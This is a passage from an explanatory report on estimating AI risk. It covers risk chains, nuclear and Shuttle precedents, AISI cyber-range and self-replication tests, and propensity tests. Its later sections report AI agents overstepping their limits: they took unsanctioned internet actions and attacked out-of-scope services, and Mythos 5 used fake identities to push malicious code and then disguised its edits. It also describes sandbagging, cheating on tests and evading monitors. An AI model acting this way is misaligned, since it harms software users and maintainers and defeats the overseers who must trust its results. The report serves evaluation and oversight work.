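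The two columns can also be used to measure risk in different ways. If every attack in the right-hand column used the system, the chance of its weaponisation in a year would be 8.6%. But the system would be responsible for only 0.07 of the 0.09 attacks a year, since 0.02 would have happened without it. And if attackers could switch to an equally good rival system, withdrawing this one would prevent almost none of the attacks. S. 2938 does not specify which measure to use, so a programme would have to report which one it used.

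### When failures share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of an incident only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Testers usually measure the steps separately, so their figure for a later step is an average over all cases rather than over only those in which the earlier steps happened.

In the loss-of-control chain, suppose testers find that the barrier fails in 5% of trials and the monitoring fails in 5% of trials. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25% of attempts in which both fail. But suppose 1% of attempts take place on a badly configured server, where the barrier is open and the monitoring receives no data, so both always fail. To keep each average at 5%, each protection must fail in about 4% of the remaining attempts. Even if those failures are independent, both protections fail in 1.16% of all attempts. This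 raises the number of incidents from 0.5 to 2.3 a year and the chance of at least one from 39% to 90%, although neither test result has changed. The calculation should have used 23% for the last step, because that is how often the monitoring fails once an agent has got through the barrier.

An agent's own behaviour can create the same link. If agents mostly try the barrier when they find a gap in it, real attempts will succeed more often than attempts that a tester orders at random. A more capable agent might also find more gaps and be better at avoiding notice, which would raise several inputs at once. In the worst case, where all three estimates are wrong in the same direction and by the same factor, the errors do not cancel, and the range in the worked chain would widen from a factor of 54 either way to a factor of 1,000.

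Links between incidents can also have the opposite effect. If one fault tends to set off ten incidents at once, an average of 0.5 incidents a year means one such burst every 20 years. The chance of at least one incident in a year is then only 5%, but that incident would usually come with nine others. Reporting only the 5% would make this system look safer than one with the same average whose incidents came separately.

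### Published models of AI risk

SaferAI, a research organisation, has gone furthest in quantifying such chains. Its general method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), calculates risk as the frequency with which a harmful sequence starts, times the probability that it runs to the end, times the harm. The method is meant to support claims such as 90% confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level. A regulator could compare such an estimate with a limit. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

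Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the four factors of the weaponisation chain: the number of actors, attempts per actor, chance of success, and damage. The team divided the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. These steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the team asked for the probability of each step given success at the one before.

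For each attack, they first estimated a baseline, the yearly loss in dollars if attackers got no real help from AI. They then linked the factors to two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They told each expert the hardest task that an AI system could complete, and the expert estimated factors such as how many groups would attempt ransomware with its help. Experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew thousands of sets of random values from these ranges and ran each set through the chain of factors. Each set used only one expert's estimates, because an expert who was pessimistic about one factor might be pessimistic about the others too.

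The work is laborious. The model for ransomware attacks on small firms needed 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight models, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five imaginary specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, AI at the level available in October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The expected loss from phishing by amateurs rose the most. Across the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors consistently drove the increase. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty either, much as in the worked chain above.

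The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, came out below the baseline. This could mean that AI tools were still hindering skilled attackers, which is the explanation given in the simulated specialists' answers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were lopsided, with a long tail of very large values, and the ranges that the simulated specialists produced in their place were often narrower and more even. That lowers the mean even if the estimated harm from a typical attack stays the same. The fall is therefore partly an artefact and is poor evidence that AI makes state espionage less dangerous.

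People and the AI model both made estimates for the ransomware model for small firms. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the AI model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates also produced a mean above the range containing the middle half of the results, so a few extreme possibilities dominated the mean, as in the loss-of-control example.

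Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against using the exact values for decisions. They publish them so that experts can find out exactly where they disagree, which is useful even if the numbers are wrong. Even accurate numbers would not give the likelihood that S. 2938 calls for, because the models estimate expected losses from a whole class of attack. Expected loss is the sensible measure for phishing, where the chance of at least one success in a year is 100% with or without AI. The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they got past its safeguards or because they run a modified copy. Two systems with the same benchmark results would therefore receive the same estimate, even if one had strong safeguards and the other had none.

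*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes a coarser approach, adapting the method used for nuclear plants to systems that adjust to new contexts and are hard to inspect. According to SaferAI's methodology paper, the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if somebody misuses it. Assessors place the result in a band that covers a wide range of odds.

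Bands are less misleading than decimals when inputs are this uncertain, but they would not solve the problem in the worked chain, because its 90% range would spread over at least four bands, each covering a factor of ten. The three-part formula also doesn't specify the period or the exposure, both of which a probability must specify.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, covers the whole process of managing risk, including how to determine severity and likelihood. It sorts unsolved problems into three kinds: those where scientists disagree about what to do, those where AI developers' habits conflict with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees what to do but too few do it. More money or a stricter law can fix the third kind much faster than the first. A developer that doesn't count its agents' runs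 has a problem of the third kind. The chance of an escape that has never been observed is a problem of the first kind, because scientists have not agreed on how to estimate it.

### The record in nuclear power and spaceflight

Other industries have used risk models for half a century, long enough to show how well the estimates hold up. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). No commercial reactor core had melted, so he could not estimate the probability by counting accidents. His team instead combined the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts in tree diagrams. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full-scope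 use of the method, in October 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way.

The Commission, which had taken over the regulation of reactors, then asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis and colleagues reported in 1978 that the method was sound and deserved wider use. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right without anybody being able to check them.

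Shared causes of failure were one of the main reasons. Operators shut a reactor down by inserting control rods, and the study's team needed to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred had a cause that disabled all three, they would all fail once in a million times. The team had no good way to choose between these assumptions, so they took the geometric mean, which is once in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

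The study's team made a different mistake when it analysed a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, and the last four of the reactor's eleven pressure-relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours. To estimate the chance of an earlier failure, which would have been more dangerous, the team assumed that such valves fail at random after an average of five and a half hours. This gives a probability of 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. But the valves had stopped working because they ran out of compressed air from a shared tank. The reviewers pointed out that the same reasoning gives a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

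Lewis and colleagues also noted that readers of the study had mistaken its medians for means, and so thought it predicted fewer failures than it did. The study's team had examined only two reactors closely but applied the results to about a hundred. The executive summary, which was all that most politicians read, understated the uncertainty.

The nuclear industry defended the figures. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a reply on behalf of the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study was probably too pessimistic, and that if it was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. American commercial reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year,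 the chance of a melt within 500 reactor-years is about 2.5%, and even four times that rate gives only 10%. One accident cannot prove a rate wrong, but this one makes it hard to accept that the study was too pessimistic.

The study did much better at identifying the main sources of risk. Its team had concluded that small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily, and the Lewis review criticised the regulator for not reflecting this in its priorities. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance, coolant then escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the accident became serious because the operators misread what was happening.

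The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the draft of a successor study, NUREG-1150, in 1989. It covered five plants individually instead of generalising from two to the whole country. For many of the unknown inputs, its analysts used a structured procedure to collect estimates from panels of specialists. They carried the spread of those estimates through to the results, which they presented as distributions. This addressed much of the criticism from Lewis's group. The uncertainty remained, but readers could see how large the analysts thought it was.

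An organisation with a stake in a risk estimate can set it far too low, as happened at NASA with the Space Shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. The Shuttle flew 135 missions and two were lost, or 1 in 68. The probability of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39% if the true chance per flight was 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

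### What carries over to AI

The warning about shared causes applies more strongly to AI than to reactors. Two reactors of the same general type can differ substantially. Lewis and colleagues mention an automatic pump cut-out, missing from many other plants, that reduced one accident risk tenfold at the plant studied. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a weakness in one exists in all. If a developer uses the same model to monitor its agents, the monitor may share the weakness it is meant to catch.

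The experience with rankings probably applies here too. Even when nobody believes the final percentage, a chain can show that the last step matters as much as the first, or that a second monitor adds little if it depends on the same data. Lewis and colleagues recommended this use where data were thin. They wanted analysts to map the sequences and set upper and lower limits where they could, without pressure to put a number on what they could not quantify. A government office legally required to supply likelihoods would feel that pressure. So would a developer that could not sell its product without a low figure, much as the Shuttle managers did.

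AI lacks the kind of failure data from which Rasmussen's team built its trees. Valves and pumps had been used in other industries for decades, so engineers had records, even if they could argue over whether those records applied to a reactor. Lewis and colleagues also accepted personal judgement from people with long experience of the equipment, since such judgement can be accurate, as racecourse odds are over time. They expected very large errors only where there was no experience at all, such as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Several steps in an AI chain also lack any such experience, including whether staff could stop an agent that was actively evading them.

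The parts of a reactor also stay the same from year to year and do not respond to being studied, so an estimate for a power station can improve over decades as operating experience accumulates. AI systems and their attackers change within months, so some of the inputs to an estimate will be out of date before anybody has checked them. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

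Data on AI agents can accumulate much faster than data on reactors did. Lewis and colleagues had about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors, and no core had melted. Agents can carry out millions of runs in a month, so the early steps of a chain, such as attempts to get past a barrier, may occur often enough to count. In the worked example, an operator who logged every run would see about 200 attempts and 10 successes a year. Chance alone would move the yearly count of attempts by only about 14% either way, far less than the factor of ten assumed above. But the 10 successes would give the operator very little evidence on how often staff fail to stop an agent in time.

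## What do capability tests show about what a system could do?

The invented chain for loss of control assumed that 5% of an agent's attempts to reach forbidden computers succeeded. A capability test can replace that kind of assumption with a measurement. Testers instruct an agent to do something harmful in a closed environment, or something harmless that needs the same skills, and count how often it succeeds. Because the agent is following instructions, the count doesn't show how often it would try the same thing unasked. It also doesn't show how much a human attacker would gain from the agent's help.

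### An agent test from start to finish

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the technical report on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest hacking test as of December 2026. The test takes place in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for rehearsing attacks. Zero Energy has "no intentionally planted route to compromise", so an agent can succeed only by finding a weakness the designers missed.

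AISI asked the agents to take control of the Windows computers in the research section of a fictional company's network. As proof, an agent had to recover a hash, or scrambled copy, of the administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that AISI gave the agents only this goal.

AISI built the environment with SpecterOps, an American security company. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections included signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, helped review the design. It found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

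Each agent had a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking software. The computer could reach the network but had no passwords, and AISI gave it no internet access. An agent also needs a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, use tools and break a long task into parts.

Testers have to limit each run by time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was 42.6 hours and $429.

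One run is not enough, because a model's output is partly random and the same agent can succeed once and then fail. In the tests behind AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, each model usually attempted each task ten times. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra attempted Zero Energy 12 times, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and an infrastructure problem cut short another.

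Obtaining a password hash is easy to score because the agent either succeeds or fails. Other tasks need a judge. When AISI asks models to write laboratory instructions, a separate AI system marks the instructions from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means something essential is missing. AISI checked the marking scheme by trying some of the instructions in a real laboratory.

Finally, testers look for cheating, in which an agent gets the answer without doing the task, for instance by finding it in the test software. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Its staff look for cheating in transcripts, which record each step an agent took.

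Some cases are hard to classify. A badly configured router in Zero Energy let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected computers without first breaking into the outer ones. The weakness was real, but AISI had not meant to include it. AISI had planted no route, so it had no list of correct solutions to compare this one with. It counted the runs as successes and disclosed that the agents had in effect started inside the network.

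### Cyber ranges in 2026

At the end of 2025, AISI reported that frontier models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version did better in May and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

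The last column of the table gives the range of underlying success rates that would fit each result, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
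| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still have about a 13% chance of succeeding in at least three more runs than the older one. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

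AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cybersecurity range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several features made the simulated network easier to attack than a well-run real one:

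- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack.
- AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. It is unclear whether this made the test easier or harder, because a larger network gives an attacker more to search but also more mistakes to find. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He also warns that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that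 a model could evade a capable security team.

Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. This is a judgement about whether vulnerable networks exist, not about how many there are or how often anyone will attack them.

Tests on real software show that the models' skill isn't confined to artificial networks, although finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Irregular, the supplier of test environments mentioned earlier, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found and exploited several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in widely used programs and mobile devices. AISI also spent two weeks using frontier models to search a staging copy of its own research platform, and found several real weaknesses.

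### Self-replication skills

An AI system that could copy itself onto computers outside its operator's control would be much harder to shut down. AISI tests for the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto other computers, and keeping it running there. The tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks use.

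AISI tracked 11 of the 20 tasks over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of its attempts. By the summer of 2025, two frontier models had exceeded 60%.

That is a steep rise, but 60% is not the chance that a model could replicate itself, which would require completing several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If a model succeeded at 60% of attempts in each of the four areas, and the results were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Uneven success rates with the same average would lower that figure. For example, it would be 7% if the model succeeded 90% of the time in two areas and 30% in the other two.

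On RepliBench, the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but had trouble copying a model onto other computers and keeping it there. The benchmark also simplifies the real tasks, and AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed outside a test. Improvement in copying a model and keeping it running would be enough to make that judgement doubtful, so a programme that published only the average score could miss the most important change.

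### Why failures prove less than successes

If a system completes a task without cheating, it can do that task in those conditions. Later tests can show that the success was a fluke, but not that it was impossible. A failure may mean that the system lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. Testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a system's full ability.

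AISI measured how much elicitation matters by spending two weeks improving the scaffold for one model. It rewrote the standing instructions, improved the command-line tool and changed how the agent handled long tasks. The model stayed the same, but its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed.

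Purpose-built tools can also affect what a model achieves in a test. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers gave six language models Incalmo, a toolkit for attacking simulated networks. Using it, all six at least partly succeeded in a simulation of the Equifax data breach, one of the costliest cyberattacks in history.

The token limit alone can determine a test's result. In the scaffold experiment, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 29 times as many, and even its fastest run probably used more than 20 million, judging by the cost. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model would probably have failed all 12 runs, and readers might have concluded that it couldn't break into a hardened network.

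Tests before release also have a deadline. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the speaker says testers often have only a short time with a new model. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. Testers can run many copies at once, but they can't make a single run finish sooner. A model that needed a week to break into Zero Energy would have failed a four-day test, even though an attacker could let it run that long.

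Test conditions can also make a system look more capable than it would be in practice, as the absence of defenders did in Zero Energy. AISI still describes its findings as a minimum. They are a minimum for the simulated network, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human adviser could only have improved the models' results, but they may not be one for a real network that people are monitoring.

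### How a scoring rule can set the result

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, measures an agent's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Testers give the agent tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to its success rates and find where the curve crosses 50%. AISI uses the same method for its cyber tasks.

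Depending on the scoring rule, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could manage tasks of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The lowest figure is a long day's work and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, so a reader who saw only one figure could form a very different view of the model depending on which one it was.

Small changes in a success rate can move a time horizon a long way, because success usually falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. Suppose also that its success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles.

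| Treatment of the 30 cheating runs | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 26 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 64 hours |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same set of runs can give horizons that differ eightfold. The longest horizons are also the least reliable. If the test set has few tasks longer than 16 hours, a 64-hour estimate depends on extending the curve beyond most of the data.

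For a risk model, how to score a run in which the agent used a shortcut depends on whether that shortcut would exist outside the test. If the agent copied the answer from one of the scoring software's files, the run should count as a failure, because no real network contains such a file. If it got in through a badly configured router, there is a good case for counting the run as a success, since real companies misconfigure routers too. A tester who applies one rule to every shortcut will therefore score some runs wrongly. Publishing the results under each rule, with the number of runs affected, at least lets readers see how much the choice of rule changes the results.

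### Deliberate underperformance

A system might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that underperformed only when it recognised a test could get approval for release and then show its full ability in use. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment on its research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite AISI's countermeasures.

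Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. In experiments, models instructed to do badly on dangerous tasks did so without getting worse at harmless ones. Some did it subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could do this even when they were several generations behind the frontier. But in its review of tests up to October 2025, it found no case in which a model had sandbagged on its own initiative.

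That absence is reassuring only if testers would have noticed sandbagging. AISI has tried to detect it with a monitor, which reads a model's answers and written reasoning, and with a probe, which looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. For small models, probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, but monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both became less accurate when AISI tried a larger model on a complex task with tools.

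Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to detect partly because it looks similar to honest mistakes. Models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, so monitors raise more false alarms on the tasks that matter most. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to underperform. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning, which would leave monitors with less to read.

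If a monitor often misses sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), a clean result shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and their monitor would catch it half the time. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. Sandbagging doesn't cast the same doubt on tests the model passes, because a model without the ability could pass only by cheating.

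### What a risk model can use

A capability test gives a conditional probability, the chance that an agent succeeds if it makes an attempt in the tested environment. In Zero Energy, the agent starts inside the network, with its safeguards off and nobody defending. An attacker using the public version of the model would also have to bypass its safeguards, get into the network and avoid the security staff.

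Suppose that the chances of those three things are 10%, 20% and 25%, and that the chance of taking control once inside is 90%. The whole attack then succeeds in 0.45% of attempts. With an older model that has a 5% chance of taking control, it succeeds in 0.025%. The improvement that the test measured therefore makes a successful attack 18 times as likely. But the test provides no evidence about the other three chances, and a tenfold error in any one of them would make the overall estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

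An attacker can also try again. A model that completes an attack in 30% of runs would succeed at least once in four independent attempts about 76% of the time. At a few hundred dollars a run, a 70% failure rate offers little protection. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI's test of Mythos Preview in April did not capture this because it did not penalise the models for actions that would set off alarms, as AISI explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

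### When low capability is enough to limit a risk

Evidence that a system lacks a capability can be enough to limit the estimate of a risk. If every route to a harm includes a step that the system cannot perform, the system won't cause that harm, whatever its users want and however weak its safeguards are. If the system succeeds at the step in at most 1 attempt in 1,000, 200 attempts a year would lead to at most 0.2 incidents a year on average.

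An argument that a system lacks a dangerous capability is attractive to a government programme because it doesn't require knowing what adversaries intend. In November 2024 AISI published a template for these "inability" arguments, which developers could use to show that a system lacked offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument depends on finding a step that no attacker can avoid. It also assumes that the testers drew out the system's full ability and that nobody will improve its tools later. Ten failures in ten runs are not enough to show inability, because a system that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

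For cyberattacks, the inability argument no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI's safety rules call a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for instance, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level of capability. An inability argument depends on ruling it out, so the argument fails even if nobody has yet shown that the model has the capability. AISI's results later supported the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

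A developer in that position has to rely on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but refusals are a different kind of protection, because an attacker can keep looking for a request that works.

The argument is also weak for biological and chemical weapons if it depends on what a model knows. By 2025, models outscored people with doctorates on AISI's questions about laboratory work, but they still struggled to design a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. Someone also still had to do the physical work, and whether that limits the risk depends on how much a system helps them.

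The evidence that self-replication risk is limited is more than a year old. In 2025, AISI found that agents were weak at copying themselves and persisting, which would be enough to limit the risk if it were still true. But agents have since become much better at breaking into computers, which could help them do both. A programme would need to repeat the tests on current models before relying on the old results.

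The best reason to think that no current system could cause a permanent, worldwide loss of control is probably still that current systems lack the ability. A system would have to keep running while governments and companies tried to shut it down, which is far harder than breaking into one undefended network. But AISI's cyber ranges test only small parts of that problem, so the conclusion rests mainly on judgement.

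Even where the argument holds now, it may not for long. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Users will be able to remove the safeguards from those models, so their developers won't be able to fall back on safeguards as OpenAI can now.

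## How often does a system act against its instructions when tested?

To estimate the likelihood of loss of control, evaluators need to know how often an agent attacks something without being told to. They measure this propensity by giving the agent a legitimate task and an opportunity to break a rule, without encouraging it to do so. They repeat the run many times and count how often the agent breaks the rule.

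OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, describes a test using some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark. Each problem requires an agent to retrieve a secret text from a target computer. OpenAI put a second secret text on a nearby service that was easier to break into but wasn't part of the target. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

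### AISI's runs of July 2026

AISI's first figures from the live internet came from a capability test that went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped every run within about an hour and then reviewed the transcripts. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

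| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

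The intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent, but some runs affected others. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and it also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. The 122 runs therefore contain less information than 122 independent trials would, and the true uncertainty is wider than 4% to 15%.

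The overall rate of 8.2% also depends on how many runs each model had. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, its rate implies that about 26 would have included an unsanctioned action. If they had all used GPT-5.6 Sol, the number would have been three or four.

The 8.2% figure comes from tests whose conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the connection only for downloading tools. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. All 122 runs were attempts at hacking challenges, so more runs of the same kind would reveal little about an agent that books travel or edits spreadsheets. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the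 behaviour was in other contexts.

### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI then built a test specifically to measure this behaviour. It looks for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target gets from somebody else. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had an AI model write 100 scenarios. Each gives an agent a hacking challenge and a list of networks it may attack. In most, the agent starts with notes showing that all its earlier attempts have failed. It seems to have internet access that nobody meant to give it, and nothing in its instructions suggests attacking outside software.

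The internet in these scenarios is simulated. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, generates the result of every command, so the agent cannot harm anyone. The team ran each scenario five times and recorded how far the agent went, from researching an outside project to trying to deliver malicious code to that project.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs hit their step limit at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. But the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour, so the 29.2% average is probably higher than the rate in ordinary hacking challenges would be.

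Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later ran the test on eight models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They read the models' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, to see why models stopped before completing an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
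| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the reasons for their scores suggest that they would behave differently if an attack were easier. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. A programme that recorded only the percentages would not detect this difference.

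Mythos 5 had a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in both the simulation and the July runs. But it attempted an attack in 60% of simulated runs, while only 21% of its July runs contained an unsanctioned action of any kind. That gap is too large to be chance and could come from the choice of scenarios, the simulation itself, or both.
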